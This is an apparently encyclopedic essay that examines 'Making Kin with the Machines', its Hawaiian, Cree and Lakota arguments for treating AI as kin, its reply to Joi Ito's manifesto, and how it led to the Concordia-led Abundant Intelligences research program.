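# "Making Kin with the Machines" and the Abundant Intelligences research program

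## Joi Ito's manifesto and the essay written in answer

In the 2018 essay "Making Kin with the Machines", Jason Edward Lewis, Noelani Arista, Archer Pechawis and Suzanne Kite draw on Hawaiian, Cree and Lakota thought to argue that AI systems belong among the human and non-human relations to whom people owe respect, and that people should not regard them as mere tools or slaves. Abundant Intelligences, a research program led from Concordia University in Montreal since 2023, builds on that argument.

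### The manifesto

"Making Kin with the Machines" is a reply to *Resisting Reduction*, a manifesto that Joi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab, published on 14 November 2017. Ito argued against the idea of the Singularity, the expectation that machine intelligence will grow exponentially until it overtakes humans and transforms their condition. He also posted the text on his own site as *Designing our Complex Future with Machines* and invited comment, planning a journal issue and then a printed book on the same theme.

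Ito starts from biology. Living processes exchange molecules, which scientists often call currencies, but there is no master currency because each molecule works only for certain processes. The output of one process is the input of another, and over billions of years these exchanges have produced systems that regulate themselves. Ito writes that "Ultimately, everything interconnects," a sentence that Lewis and the others later take up. He says modern civilisation runs mainly on money and power, and he compares companies that grow without regard to their surroundings to cancers. He sees belief in the Singularity as the same worship of growth applied to computing, and he calls it a religion. Its followers, the Singularitarians, believe that the world is knowable and that computers can simulate it, so enough computing power will solve every problem.

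His arguments against them vary in strength. An S-curve looks much like an exponential before it levels off, so fast growth so far does not prove that growth will continue without limit. This is correct, but it leaves open when growth will level off. His claim that more computation makes people only more computationally powerful, not more intelligent, is closer to an assertion. He then recalls what happened when earlier generations applied simple scientific ideas to society. B. F. Skinner's work on reinforcement encouraged the drill that many schools still rely on, and the eugenicists' crude picture of heredity helped fuel the Nazi genocide.

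Ito draws on Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of feedback and control. He takes from Wiener the moral warning that when an organisation uses people "as cogs and levers and rods", it matters little that they are flesh and blood. But Ito thinks the cybernetics of Wiener's day assumed an observer who could stand outside a system, understand it and regulate it. No one can do that with climate change or poverty, because they arise in systems that include their observers, and often from earlier attempts at control.

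Ito therefore proposes "extended intelligence". He argues that the phrase "artificial intelligence" suggests something separate from people and other systems, when attention should go to the whole that humans and machines form together. He wants designers to work as participants in that whole, follow the rule "Humility over Control", and judge the result by its flourishing, which he defines as vigor and health rather than scale or power.

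### The competition and the authors

In February 2018 the *Journal of Design and Science*, a joint venture of the Media Lab and the MIT Press, invited anyone to submit an essay responding to the manifesto. The call, MIT Media Lab's *Resisting Reduction*, asked for an abstract of up to 300 words and, from the semi-finalists, an essay of 3,000 to 5,000 words. According to MIT ACT, the university's program in art, culture and technology, the competition drew over 260 abstracts and led to 50 invitations to write a full essay, from which 10 winners were chosen by double-blind review. Each winning essay earned $10,000. Ito had conceived the competition with Amy Brand, the director of the MIT Press, according to MIT News' *Reveling in a complex, unknowable future*, and his laboratory, the Media Lab, provided part of the money. One of the winners was "Making Kin with the Machines", written by four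 people, which called Ito's proposal "doggedly narrow". The journal published it on 16 July 2018, and it later became the first chapter of the book *Against Reduction* (2021).

Lewis, who is Hawaiian and Samoan, is a digital media theorist, poet and software designer at Concordia. Arista, a Hawaiian historian, taught Hawaiian and American history at the University of Hawaiʻi at Mānoa. Pechawis is an artist who writes as a nēhiyaw, a Plains Cree person. Kite, an Oglala Lakota performance artist, visual artist and composer, was then a doctoral student at Concordia. The essay opens and closes with jointly written sections. In the sections between, Arista, Pechawis and Kite each write in the first person from a different body of thought.

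### The joint argument

Two philosophical terms recur throughout: an epistemology is an account of what knowledge is and how people gain it, and an ontology is an account of what kinds of beings exist and what standing each has. In many Indigenous epistemologies, Lewis and colleagues write, "Man is neither height nor centre of creation", and kinship extends to animals, plants, wind, rocks, mountains and oceans. Communities have kept the languages and protocols (customary rules for acting rightly toward another being) that let them stay in conversation with these kin. On this view, knowledge is largely a matter of conduct. In *The Moral Epistemology of First Nations Stories*, the philosopher Jim Cheney similarly contrasts the West's emphasis on belief with the emphasis in Indigenous worlds on practice, experience and story.

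The four authors say Ito sees that everything interconnects and repeats Wiener's warning against treating human beings as tools. But he still puts human flourishing first, which they call a "stubborn Enlightenment conceit". People who already count rocks and rivers as relations ask instead where machines whose behaviour looks increasingly sentient fit among those relations, and what people owe them. In place of extended intelligence, the four propose an extended "circle of relationships", the network of human and non-human kin to whom one owes respect and reciprocity. It would include network daemons (programs that run in the background of a computer), robot dogs, today's AI and eventually "strong" AI, by which they mean machines capable of experiencing consciousness.

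The list includes daemons, and hardly anyone thinks that a background program feels anything, so admission to the circle cannot depend on a test for consciousness. This sets the essay apart from most writing on the moral standing of AI, which begins by asking whether a system can suffer. Some peoples count stones as kin, but that does not show that a newly manufactured thing is kin too. The joint pages mostly assume that step, so the Hawaiian, Cree and Lakota parts have to supply the reasons.

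The essay's first image comes from Leroy Little Bear, a Blackfoot philosopher and educator, who compares the human brain to a radio parked at one station, unable to pick up the animals, rocks and trees broadcasting on all the others. The essay takes the comparison from *Listening to Stones*, Hill's magazine account of a day's walk with Little Bear in southern Alberta. The words it quotes are Hill's paraphrase, but Little Bear's directly quoted remarks are similar. He tells Hill that people act as a conduit for waves that are always there, and that what they pick up depends on where they are tuned. If human perception covers only a narrow band, then failing to notice a mind in a rock or a machine is poor evidence that none is there, though it isn't evidence that one is there either. Little Bear was talking about bears, eagles, rocks and plants, and the essay extends his idea to computers.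 The essay also credits Hill's article with a statement by Little Bear that knowledge is the relationship one has to "all my relations", meaning everything in creation, but the article does not contain that statement.

"Making Kin with the Machines" takes an account of respect from Vine Deloria Jr., a Dakota philosopher. For Deloria, respect involves both the self-discipline to act responsibly toward other forms of life and the effort to communicate and make covenants with them on terms agreeable to both sides. The essay connects self-discipline to the need for more diverse thinking about AI, and covenant-making to planning what the relationship with AI should become. It does not explain how a present-day program could agree to a covenant.

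Deloria, like Little Bear, was writing about living things. Kite later quotes his remark that "any damn fool" can treat a living thing like a machine, which seems to assume that machines are things one may push around. Kite makes a serious argument in reply, though one that goes well beyond Deloria's, that an ontology that allows even one object to be enslaved leaves no entity safe.

"Making Kin with the Machines" gives place as much weight as kinship. It argues that Indigenous epistemologies do not treat abstraction or generalisation as a higher form of thought. World views arise from particular territories, and knowledge is what allows a person "to walk a good path through the territory". Computing is hard to fit into this view because websites, games, data stores and intelligent machines seem to be nowhere in particular. The essay asks how Indigenous people can reconcile the bodily experience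 of being on the land with the disembodied experience of virtual spaces, and how they might claim this new territory as their own. It also takes up the anthropologist Genevieve Bell's question of where AI's country is, if it has one, and answers that the country to which AI now belongs shuts out most of the world's ways of knowing.

That complaint leads to the essay's harshest passage, in which the authors see "striking parallels" between the Singularitarians' habits of mind and those of the people who colonised North America and the Pacific and enslaved millions of Black people. They write that Singularitarians want to harness the abilities and the mana (a Hawaiian word for power or life force) of AI to benefit "their tribe first and foremost". Ito had argued that Singularitarians are wrong about the world, which is too messy to compute. The authors also object to who would gain, and they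 speak as people whose ancestors heard "scientist and preacher alike" declare them non-human. The historical comparison is thinly supported, because they quote no Singularitarian, only Ito's hostile description, and two groups can both believe the world is there to be mastered without sharing a programme of conquest. Their narrower point holds up better. People have made excuses before for treating the human-like as slaves, and the authors think that the habit debases every human relationship it touches, including the master's.

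### How human-centred is the manifesto?

The main evidence against Ito in "Making Kin with the Machines" is a passage in which he welcomes guidelines for designing AI "around human well-being" from the IEEE, an engineers' association that sets technical standards. The essay italicizes "human" but cuts the quotation short. Ito's next words are "instead of around economic impact", so he was contrasting people with profit, not ranking people above rivers or robots. The essay also omits that, in the same paragraph, Ito praises both the Shinto priests who have rebuilt the Ise Shrine every twenty years for 1,300 years to celebrate nature's renewal, and conservation work that supports the flourishing of Indigenous people.

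The phrase "human flourishing" also does not occur in the original version of the manifesto, which "Making Kin with the Machines" cites. Ito applies "flourishing" to ecosystems and to systems in general, and he ends with the hope that people can flourish in harmony with nature rather than by controlling it. The phrase does occur in the Media Lab's announcement of the journal issue, *JoDS Issue 3*, which invites readers to imagine "a new approach to increase human flourishing". The charge is therefore accurate about how the laboratory presented the project, but loose about Ito's own wording.

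The criticism applies better to what Ito leaves out. In the manifesto, machines augment people and, more importantly to Ito, complex systems. He wants machines to be responsible and aware parts of those systems, but never asks whether anyone owes them anything. Even the line from Wiener protects only people, using cogs and levers to represent what a person should not become. A WIRED article that the laboratory reposted, *A plea for AI that serves humanity*, presents extended intelligence as a way to think of AI as "a tool for the good of the many". The words are the reporter's, but they are a fair reading of the idea, and the four authors object to treating AI as a tool.

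Two weeks after the essay appeared, Ito published a column in WIRED, *Why Westerners fear robots and the Japanese do not*, that reads almost as a concession, although it does not mention the essay. Writing as a follower of Shinto, he questions whether being human gives people the right to exploit animals, tools or robots, and he asks for respect for, and spiritual dialogue with, "all things" rather than a merely human-centred outlook. He does not say whether he had changed his mind or had always thought this. He also makes the kind of generalization that the four authors avoid, such as "Native Americans listen to and talk to the wind."

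The two texts still differ, though less over human-centredness than over what connection means. Ito's sentence about everything interconnecting closes a passage on metabolism, in which matter and energy pass from one process to the next and success is measured by the health of the whole. But a healthy system could still treat some of its members badly. Kinship binds particular beings to one another, with duties on both sides. "Making Kin with the Machines" does not reject human flourishing, but states at the end that "we flourish only when all of our kin flourish." This standard is more demanding than Ito's because it gives each relation a claim of its own.

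### The limits that the authors set

The authors say they do not speak for their own communities or for Indigenous peoples in general, and they invite correction from elders and knowledge-keepers as well as the wider public. They also say there is no single Indigenous epistemology. They use the term to group frameworks from nations in North America and the Pacific that regard non-humans in some similar ways, and they note that thought varies within nations as well as between them.

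They were also cautious about the technology. In 2018 they thought machines with full human intelligence were a long way off and conscious machines even further, and they expected that turning concepts like theirs into hardware requirements and software specifications would take a long time. They wanted to start anyway, because the assumptions engineers make early get "baked into" machines for decades.

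The last and most consequential admission in "Making Kin with the Machines" is that its authors do not know whether distinctive frameworks like theirs can scale into general guidelines for ethical relationships with AI. "But we must try," they add. Their own account of knowledge makes the attempt harder than that sentence suggests. If a world view grows out of a particular territory and guides people through it, a guideline meant to apply everywhere has already lost part of what made it knowledge. The essay does not resolve this difficulty.

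## The Hawaiian, Cree and Lakota cases for treating AI as kin

Arista, Pechawis and Kite each try to explain, in separate sections of "Making Kin with the Machines", how a newly made thing can join a family of ancestors, animals and land. Their answers differ more than the shared title suggests.

### Arista: AI as land that feeds people

Noelani Arista writes AI as ʻĀIna, a play on ʻāina, the Hawaiian word for land, and suggests treating it "as we would all that nourishes and supports us." She means the wordplay seriously, because she regards kaona, the layering of several meanings in one word, as the normal way of thinking among the peoples of the Pacific.

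The pun draws on the story of Hāloa. Wākea, the sky, and his daughter Hoʻohōkūikalani had a stillborn child, Hāloa, and kalo (taro), the staple food of Hawaiians, grew from his buried body. Hawaiians trace their descent from the couple's second child, also named Hāloa, so the plant is their elder brother. Kamehameha Schools, a Hawaiian school system, explains that younger siblings must care for and respect the elder ones, who protect and feed them in return. According to Kumukahi, a website about Hawaiian culture, this kinship extends through kalo to the land and the rest of the natural world. Arista adds that people still keep the custom of not arguing at a meal when poi, made from pounded kalo, is on the table.

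Kinship in this story is an exchange of care for food, and it is unclear which of the two a machine would provide. The name ʻĀIna puts AI in the place of the land, the elder that feeds. But people made AI, and it would be the youngest member of any family it joined. Arista does not say which role AI would have, although the elder and the younger owe different things. AI also lacks the land's long record of feeding people. ʻĀIna therefore makes more sense as a standard for AI to meet than as a description of the AI that existed in 2018.

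Arista measures that standard by pono, which means what is correct, balanced and beneficial. She recalls that King Kamehameha III, celebrating the restoration of Hawaiian rule in 1843, declared that pono perpetuates the life of the land. In her view, we can judge the quality of life only by the health of land and people together, in this generation and later ones. In Hawaiian thought, it is "difficult and outright unrewarding" to reduce pono to the benefit of one person. She argues that present-day AI fails this test because people imagine it as a tool or slave that adds to the mana (power, prestige) and wealth of its developers alone. She thinks this one-sidedness upsets relations between people and AI and among people, and threatens what the earth can sustain.

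Two of those three harms can be checked whether or not an AI has any inner life, which makes this the most usable part of Arista's argument. It is also the part least specific to AI, since one could say the same of a railway or an oil company. Arista leaves the AI's own standing open, asking what kind of mana it might have in relation with people.

Arista's example of learning within a relationship is "365 Days of Aloha", a Facebook group she started in 2015. The tourist industry had made aloha mean little more than "love, hello and goodbye", and she set out to restore its depth with one word a day, drawing on songs, chants and proverbs. Definitions alone didn't convey enough, so she imagined that she was training a virtual audience and added images, video and recordings of chants and hula. She also asked for corrections to her mistranslations and other mistakes. The Hawaiian phrase for teaching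 and learning in both directions is aʻo aku aʻo mai. The project was revived in 2020, according to Shekon Neechie's profile *Noelani M. Arista*.

In that project, however, all the correction was between people. Arista writes that humans are not above learning from new things such as AI, but she gives no example in the essay. She came closer in a 2022 Marketplace interview, *What we can learn from an Indigenous approach to AI*, where she suggested a talking AI that would let learners practise Hawaiian without shame before they try it in company. This is a modest and believable example of AI that nourishes people. She would also limit what machines may learn in return. In *I ka wā ma mua, ka wā ma hope*, written after a 2019 workshop, she says she wants to protect knowledge by kapu (restriction), as her ancestors did, because inexact versions spread so fast in digital form.

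### Pechawis: younger siblings and hostile dinner guests

Archer Pechawis assumes a science-fiction future in which machines are conscious and have avatars that let them mix with humans. He relies on Keith Goulet, a knowledge and language keeper, for the Cree concepts, and says any errors are his own.

In Plains Cree everything is either animate or inanimate, and Pechawis stresses that neither category is better. A record player is animate, while a record, a radio and a television set are not. A thing's category can also change, as with certain toys that are inanimate until a child plays with them.

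Linguists would caution against relying heavily on this. According to the Algonquian Linguistic Atlas' *Gender*, "animate" and "inanimate" are merely useful names for two classes of noun. Socks, for example, are animate, but shoes are inanimate. No single criterion covers the animate class, though many of its members have some link with life, including spiritual life in the case of the pipe and the stone. In the Government of Canada's *Grammatical gender in the Cree language* (2019), the linguist Arden Ogg and Dorothy Thunder, a first-language speaker of Plains Cree, call such assignments arbitrary, noting that a raspberry is animate and a strawberry is not.

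Pechawis's point about flexibility has better support. Dahlstrom (1995), in *Motivation vs. Predictability in Algonquian Gender*, studied Fox, a language related to Cree. The Fox word for stone is normally inanimate, but it becomes animate in a text where a man prays to a stone heated for a sweat lodge. In another text a character speaks to a house, but the word for house stays inanimate. Among newer words, "automobile" is animate, while "tractor" and "jet" are inanimate. Dahlstrom concludes that the shifts carry cultural meaning but that no rule predicts them. How people treat a thing can therefore change the class of its noun, but nobody can tell from a noun's class whether a machine is a relative.

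The grammar matters little, because Pechawis says that all things, animate or inanimate, have a place in the circle of kinship, or wahkohtowin. The Cree word for land is grammatically inanimate, yet land is among the relations that Cree people most respect. In early 2018 Pechawis and his wife gave a dinner for mostly Native friends from several nations. When he raised the idea of accepting AIs as kin, most of the guests opposed it, some so vehemently that it surprised him. Their opposition is hard to explain if everything already has a place in the circle.

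Goulet reacted differently when Pechawis telephoned him that May. He began with how to address an AI. A younger one would be nisîmis, "my younger brother or sister", an older sister would be nimis, and there would be aunts and uncles too. When asked whether he would accept an AI into his own circle, Goulet thought about it and answered "yes, but with a proviso." He said he would treat a baby giraffe differently from his baby grandchild, as most people would. He also expected many Cree people to refuse outright, and Pechawis agrees. The proviso helps with the puzzle about the dinner guests because it means a being can have a place in the circle without having a grandchild's place. Pechawis infers that acceptance depends partly on how human, or perhaps how natural, a being seems.

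One guest later emailed that they were cautious about making AI kin because companies and others had already advanced it as "exploitative, capitalist technology." Pechawis calls such concerns valid, then says that Cree understanding "tells us these machines are our kin" and that the job is to imagine relationships based on love, not fear. This hardly answers the objection, because the guest was worried about who builds AI and for what purpose, and people's affection for a product may benefit its seller.

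Pechawis shares the worry, though he closes with an appeal to love. He fears anonymous intelligences that carry out the strategies of governments and corporations, rather than a rogue machine that destroys humanity. These intelligences would act on the same values that fostered genocide against Indigenous peoples, with even less public accountability. He expects each AI to differ according to its mission, its programming languages and, above all, its developers' cultural assumptions, so he proposes that Indigenous people build their own. Cree developers would create programming languages grounded in nēhiyaw nisitohtamowin, or Cree understanding, which he describes as doing something with what one knows.

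Jon Corbett, a Nehiyaw-Métis artist and scholar, had begun similar work in 2014. In Corbett's *Programming with Cree# and Ancestral Code* (2023), a program opens with a command named after smudging, the ceremonial use of sweetgrass or sage smoke for cleansing. The command clears the screen, variables and cache. A conditional branch is a river, which can divide, end or rejoin its main course, an idea Corbett took from a team translating the language C# into Hawaiian. A block that runs once is a winter, and its lines run in random order because Cree people recognise that some things are beyond an individual's control. The programs turn transcribed stories into moving images. They show that Pechawis's idea works for code that people write line by line. But a machine-learning system gets most of its behaviour from its data and training, which a new programming language would not change.

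Another limit Pechawis sees is that Indigenous people make up only about 5 percent of Canada's population and 2 percent of the US population, so even at best they would produce a tiny share of the world's AI. Sapignoli and Hudson (2026) still describe the movements behind Indigenous-led AI as nascent. Because of these small numbers, Pechawis's second proposal is hospitality toward AIs that others have built. He suggests that self-aware machines might be curious about people, and that Cree hosts could teach them the language, include them in cultural life and, depending on the AI and the hosts, perhaps invite them to sacred ceremonies.

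### Kite: ceremony, spirits and stones

Suzanne Kite asks how people can make relations with AI without an ontology that defines who can be a relation. Part of her answer is the Lakota huŋká ceremony, which makes relatives. Kite quotes the ethnographer James Walker, who wrote that it gives two persons a particular relationship and relates them to everyone else who has gone through it. The ceremony is expensive because it requires presents and a feast, and whoever wants to become huŋká should give all their possessions and ask family and friends to give as well.

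Kite's account of the huŋká ceremony comes closer than anything else in the essay to explaining how a newcomer could become kin, because people make the tie by giving rather than inheriting it. Kite acknowledges that the ceremony is for human relatives, but she takes reciprocity from it as the framework for relations with all beings. She could have used a non-human precedent. In *We Are All Related*, Posthumus (2018) recounts how White Buffalo Woman, a holy being, brought the Lakota the sacred pipe and through it established kinship between human and non-human persons. That kinship also had a beginning, although it took a holy being to start it. The huŋká ceremony sets an awkward standard for AI companies, which sell access to their systems, because it requires a person who wants a relative to give things away.

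Kite next explains that in Lakota cosmology a powerful entity, Tákuškaŋškaŋ, gives breath (niyá) and spirit (šiču), and that spirits come from the stars. Humans can see spirits, draw them out and even bribe them, but cannot create them. She contrasts this with science fiction in which a machine wakes by its own will or a man brings it to life like a god. On the Lakota view, neither an engineer nor the AI itself could create an AI's spirit. Kite asks whether machines already contain spirits but does not answer.

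She calls what lies behind all this wakȟáŋ, the sacred, or "that which cannot be understood". She quotes George Sword, an Oglala holy man, who called it the basis of kinship among humans and between humans and non-humans. Because this kinship rests on something beyond understanding, recognizing it cannot depend on first having a theory of consciousness.

Kite's most concrete argument is about stones. Her grandfather, Standing Cloud (Bill Stover), held stones in his hand and said that these ancestors would speak through him about what they saw and knew. Kite writes that stones see, know, speak and want to help. She argues that because AI is made of code and materials from the earth, forming a relationship with AI also means forming one with "the mines and the stones." Making that relationship ethical requires reconsidering the standing of every part of AI, including the mined materials.

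A reader who doesn't regard stones as ancestors can still accept much of this, because mining affects people too. Garcia, in *There Is No "Artificial" Intelligence*, reports on a talk that Kite and Lewis gave in Montreal in 2019 and applies the argument to coltan, a metal ore used in electronic devices. Garcia writes that people who treat coltan as a mere resource find it easier to ignore the civil wars and human rights abuses around its mining. But the argument applies just as well to a phone or a games console as to AI, and it leaves open whether people may mine their kin at all. Kite went further in the talk and said that people who build AI "in a completely good way" need not fear a murderous cyborg. That seems too hopeful, since people could build a dangerous system from ethically mined metal.

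### Which machines count

Pechawis and Kite have different machines in mind. His likely kin are conscious AIs, which did not exist when he wrote, and their acceptance is conditional. Hers include hardware that people already own. Kite says she is "not making an argument about which entities qualify as relations", and that Lakota ontology makes the question irrelevant. A little earlier, though, she offers an answer to it, suggesting that whatever has interiority can be in relation. "Interiority" is the anthropologist Philippe Descola's term for mind, soul or consciousness, including feelings and the ability to dream.

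The two statements are consistent if nearly everything has interiority, because requiring interiority then excludes almost nothing. Kite's list of beings with interiority includes rocks, trees and weather, but also regalia and weapons, so a being can have interiority even if people made it. A philosopher who borrowed Descola's definition without the Lakota ontology would still have to ask whether a given AI has feelings. Pechawis asks whether an AI gains a spirit when it becomes self-aware or whether machines already have spirits, and leaves the question open. Kite's cosmology rules out a machine that generates its own spirit.

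Lewis has since warned against ignoring these differences. In The Good Robot's *Jason Edward Lewis on Indigenous Work in AI* (2022), he repeated a saying of Kite's that all stones can speak but only some will speak to you, and added that in other traditions stones are not relations at all. He said much depends on protocol: who may talk to a being, how, and what the community remembers of earlier conversations. Arista's kapu is an example of such protocol. Pechawis can imagine a fluent AI as a guest at a sacred ceremony, while Arista wants to keep some knowledge out of digital circulation. They could both be right about their own communities, but the essay does not give engineers a single rule to follow.

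### What people would owe an AI, and what it would owe them

Kinship in these traditions carries obligations. The Aseniwuche Winewak Nation's *ᐊᐧᐦᑯᐦᑐᐃᐧᐣ wahkôtowin* (2021), a Cree nation's guide based partly on interviews with its elders, treats kinship as a principle, with related laws, that governs conduct. A person's place among relatives determines what others may expect of them. Humans and the rest of creation also have obligations to each other. One man interviewed for the guide gave the example of caribou, saying that the nation should protect their habitat for the nation's own well-being. A companion guide from the Aseniwuche Winewak Nation (2021) extends respect to inanimate beings too, and warns that how people treat the land may have consequences for later generations.

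"Making Kin with the Machines" is fairly specific about what people who build AI owe to other people and to the earth. They should share the power it brings, consider later generations and take responsibility for the mining AI depends on. The essay is much less specific about what people owe the AI itself. They should not treat it as a slave, and on Goulet's account they should address it by the right term. Pechawis would also have them teach it and show it hospitality. Owners routinely switch off, copy, retrain and sell AI systems, but the essay does not address whether they may do so to an AI that someone else calls nisîmis.

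The duties an AI would owe its human relatives are even vaguer. Hāloa feeds his younger brother, but neither Arista nor the others say what an AI must do to keep its place, or what its relatives may do if it harms them. This omission matters for accountability. At the Montreal talk, Lewis argued that calling AI a tool lets developers forget that it is a product of human effort and hand responsibility to the machine. Calling it a relative could have the same effect, because people usually expect grown relatives to answer for their own conduct. The dinner guest's objection also applies here, since a family might have good reason to exclude an exploitative system even if it is kin.

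## From the essay to the Abundant Intelligences research program

Pechawis's dinner guest distrusted AI because of who was building it and why. In the work that grew out of "Making Kin with the Machines", that worry came to matter more than whether a machine can be a relative.

### Two workshops in Honolulu

The essay began in conversations between Arista and Lewis, who had already worked together on two videogame workshops in Honolulu. Arista forwarded the journal's call to Lewis. According to the Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Working Group's *Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Position Paper* (2020), Arista also suggested collaborators when CIFAR, a Canadian research institute, invited proposals for workshops on AI and society. These collaborators included Angie Abdilla, a Trawlwoolway (Aboriginal Tasmanian) researcher, and ʻŌiwi Parker Jones, a Hawaiian scholar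 interested in expressing Hawaiian culture through computation.

Thirty-five people from communities across Aotearoa New Zealand, Australia, North America and the Pacific accepted invitations. They held a brainstorm on 1 and 2 March 2019 and a writing residency from 26 May to the start of June. The Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Working Group lists Kite as the global coordinator. At the first workshop, the participants agreed to keep the audio recordings to themselves and to review the position paper before publication, so that knowledge not meant for outsiders would stay among them.

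The organisers asked what "our relationship with AI" should be from an Indigenous perspective. Kinship was only one of the answers. Notes from the first day record the view that thanking a system is the same as thanking a relative, but also the views that AI is a medium like painting or dance and that elders might end up talking only to non-human surrogates. Another proposal was to treat AI as a skabe, an Anishinaabe term for an unobtrusive, respected helper at a ceremony, as a middle way between slave and tyrant. A skabe's job is clearer than a younger brother's, so the proposal partly explains what an AI would owe people.

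### The position paper

Davidson (2020) announced the position paper for CIFAR that July. The paper opens with seven design guidelines and has fourteen contributions, including essays, fiction, poetry and an account of a working prototype. The second guideline states that AI systems are "part of the circle of relationships" and that their place and status depend on each community's protocols. The introduction is more careful, reporting that workshop participants asked whether AI should have a place in the circle at all and, if so, how to bring it in.

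Most of the other guidelines concern who has control. Designers should work with specific communities and answer to them first, and communities should decide how others collect and use their data. The Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Working Group also wants ethical review to cover hardware from the extraction of its materials to their return to the earth, which is close to Kite's argument about mines and stones. Kite's chapter turns that argument into a procedure, using the steps for building a sweat lodge as a guide to building a computer, and ends with questions to ask at each stage. Ashley Cordes, a Coquille media scholar, considers what an AI might need if people treated it as kin, a question the essay had neglected. Pechawis wrote none of the signed chapters.

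The prototype was Hua Kiʻi, an app designed to recognise objects and supply the Hawaiian words for them. An all-Indigenous team, with Arista as its historian, developed it over five days at the second workshop. They had to rely on software modules based on non-Indigenous models of language and on digital dictionaries that were often flawed products of colonial history. Hua Kiʻi fits Arista's hope for AI that nourishes people, but it is an ordinary tool, and people can learn words from it without regarding it as a relative.

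Hēmi Whaanga, a Māori linguist, contributed a chapter warning that AI could extend colonial exploitation by appropriating traditional knowledge on a global scale. Whaanga went on to direct Abundant Intelligences with Lewis, and this risk has remained one of the program's main concerns.

### From an article to a grant

*From Impoverished Intelligence to Abundant Intelligences* (Lewis, 2021) argues that the AI industry and its academic partners have a problem of epistemology rather than ethics, and that persistent bias is a symptom of it. The essay was about how people should treat AI, whereas this article is about what the people who build AI take knowledge and intelligence to be. Lewis's talk *Future Imaginaries of Abundant Intelligences* makes a similar argument and blames frameworks that define the knower as an individual motivated by "selfish utilitarianism".

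The claim attracted substantial funding. The New Frontiers in Research Fund's *Indigenous-Led AI* puts the Canadian government's grant at more than $22 million, while The Eastern Door's *Making space for Indigenous AI* puts it at almost $23 million. The Abundant Intelligences website gives the funding period as 1 March 2023 to 28 February 2029. The MacArthur Foundation's *Concordia University* lists a further $500,000 in flexible support.

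*Abundant intelligences* (Lewis, Whaanga and Yolgörmez, 2024), the founding paper, sets out the program's ideas and methods. The program's two directors wrote it with Ceyda Yolgörmez, a postdoctoral fellow. According to The Eastern Door, the paper presents research and writing done for the grant application, which explains why so much of it is in the future tense.

### Is the essay the program's foundation?

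Chronogram, a Hudson Valley magazine, reported in March 2026 that "Making Kin with the Machines" is "widely considered the founding text" of Indigenous AI. Lewis and colleagues give the essay a smaller role in their 2024 paper. They begin their history in 2016 with Abdilla and Fitch, who drew parallels between pattern recognition in robotics and the pattern thinking of Aboriginal Songlines, which map territory orally. They then cite Kesserwan, who suggested in February 2018, five months before the essay appeared, that Innu concepts of non-human agency might help people fit AI into human life. They say that Abdilla's work and the essay together led to the workshops.

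The paper does draw on the essay in places. It quotes the passage about languages and protocols for dialogue with non-human kin, repeats Little Bear's comparison of the brain to a radio, and credits the essay with the idea behind the Hawaiian research. But on how to conduct research, it cites other Indigenous scholars, such as Linda Tuhiwai Smith on long-term, reciprocal relationships with communities. The essay can fairly be called the foundation of the Hawaiian work, but for the program as a whole it was one important source among several.

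### Intelligence as a relation

The program's central claim is that intelligence lies in relations rather than being a property of a single agent. Lewis and colleagues develop this claim by criticising AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's 2007 definition of intelligence as an agent's "general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

They like that Legg and Hutter's definition makes intelligence depend on what happens between an agent and its surroundings. But they object that it starts with a self-contained agent and credits the intelligence to that agent alone. Every agent enters social, cultural and material relations that existed before it, and they think those relations matter as much to intelligence as the agent does. The relations also help determine which goals are worth achieving. For example, a farming system that raises this year's harvest by exhausting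 the soil is intelligent if the goal is this year's harvest, but foolish if the goal is land that can feed the next generation. Legg and Hutter's definition gives no basis for choosing between those goals.

A defender of the definition could reply that it leaves room for care and community, because an environment can contain other people and an agent's goal can be their welfare. Lewis told the New Frontiers in Research Fund that all the cultures on the team would see a "rational, goal-seeking, self-serving agent" as selfish, foolish and unintelligent, but Lewis added "self-serving" to the definition. The criticism works better against another definition that the paper quotes, from a 2016 Stanford study panel, in which an intelligent entity functions "appropriately and with foresight in its environment". What is appropriate depends on whose environment it is and what the people there value.

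The paper also criticizes the definition's origins. Legg and Hutter drew on a statement about intelligence that Linda Gottfredson published in the Wall Street Journal in 1994 with 52 signatories. The same statement ranked racial groups by average IQ, and 20 of the signatories had received money from the Pioneer Fund, which financed research meant to prove Black people genetically inferior. Lewis and colleagues overstate the connection when they say that Legg and Hutter's conception "relies heavily" on this framework. The wording Legg and Hutter adopted mentions neither race nor IQ tests, and they said they did not fully agree with Gottfredson. This history is a good reason to ask what a definition leaves out, but it does not show that Legg and Hutter's definition is false.

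The relational account also has a practical weakness. Designers need to know whether a new version of a system is better than the last, but the paper offers no measure to replace Legg and Hutter's. It leaves that judgement to the knowledge holders and community members who try the prototypes. This suits a tool made for one community, but makes it hard to show AI researchers elsewhere that the relational approach produces more intelligent systems.

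### Questions, axes and phases

Three questions guide the program. How can existing computational methods fit into Indigenous knowledge systems? How can people develop new methods within Indigenous communities that help those communities flourish? And how can the results guide AI in general toward "a more humane future"?

The work has three axes. Integrations explores ways to combine Indigenous knowledge practices with those of AI researchers. Imaginaries uses workshops and speculative design to picture the AI that communities would want. Intelligences addresses technical problems in language, storytelling, care of the environment, systems of many interacting agents, and how people learn from their culture. Abundant Intelligences planned to emphasise each axis for two years, in that order.

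Projects go through six phases, which may overlap: understand, imagine, formalize, develop, implement and integrate. Researchers first listen to a community and build trust, then imagine with its members how computing might serve their knowledge. Next they put that knowledge into a form machines can read, build datasets and models from it, test these with knowledge holders, and finally bring the result into community life.

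The third phase, "formalize", is the hardest to reconcile with the essay, which denied that abstraction is a higher form of thought and tied knowledge to particular territories. Lewis and colleagues agree that Indigenous knowledge requires keeping the complexity of lived experience, and that much of it is held in stories, songs and dance rather than text. Yet formalizing means selecting key concepts and relationships and encoding them as symbols. The later phases let a community reject a poor translation, but they cannot ensure that a good one exists.

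Requiring consent also limits how much data researchers can collect. In Concordia University's *A new research program led by Concordia is Indigenizing artificial intelligence*, Lewis says that working ethically with communities, rather than scraping the internet, yields "miniscule amounts of data" by industry standards. Lewis hopes the shortage will push researchers toward methods that suit small languages. This hope is reasonable, but most recent progress in AI has come from systems trained on very large amounts of data.

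### Soil in Hawaiʻi

Local research groups called Pods do most of the program's work with nearby communities. In the 2024 paper, Lewis and colleagues list four Pods and hope for at least six. The Hawaiʻi Pod, at the Create(x) media laboratory of the University of Hawaiʻi–West Oʻahu, has the clearest link to the essay. Lewis and colleagues write that the idea of using soil health as a model for Indigenous AI emerged among scholars of Hawaiʻi with Arista's ʻĀIna.

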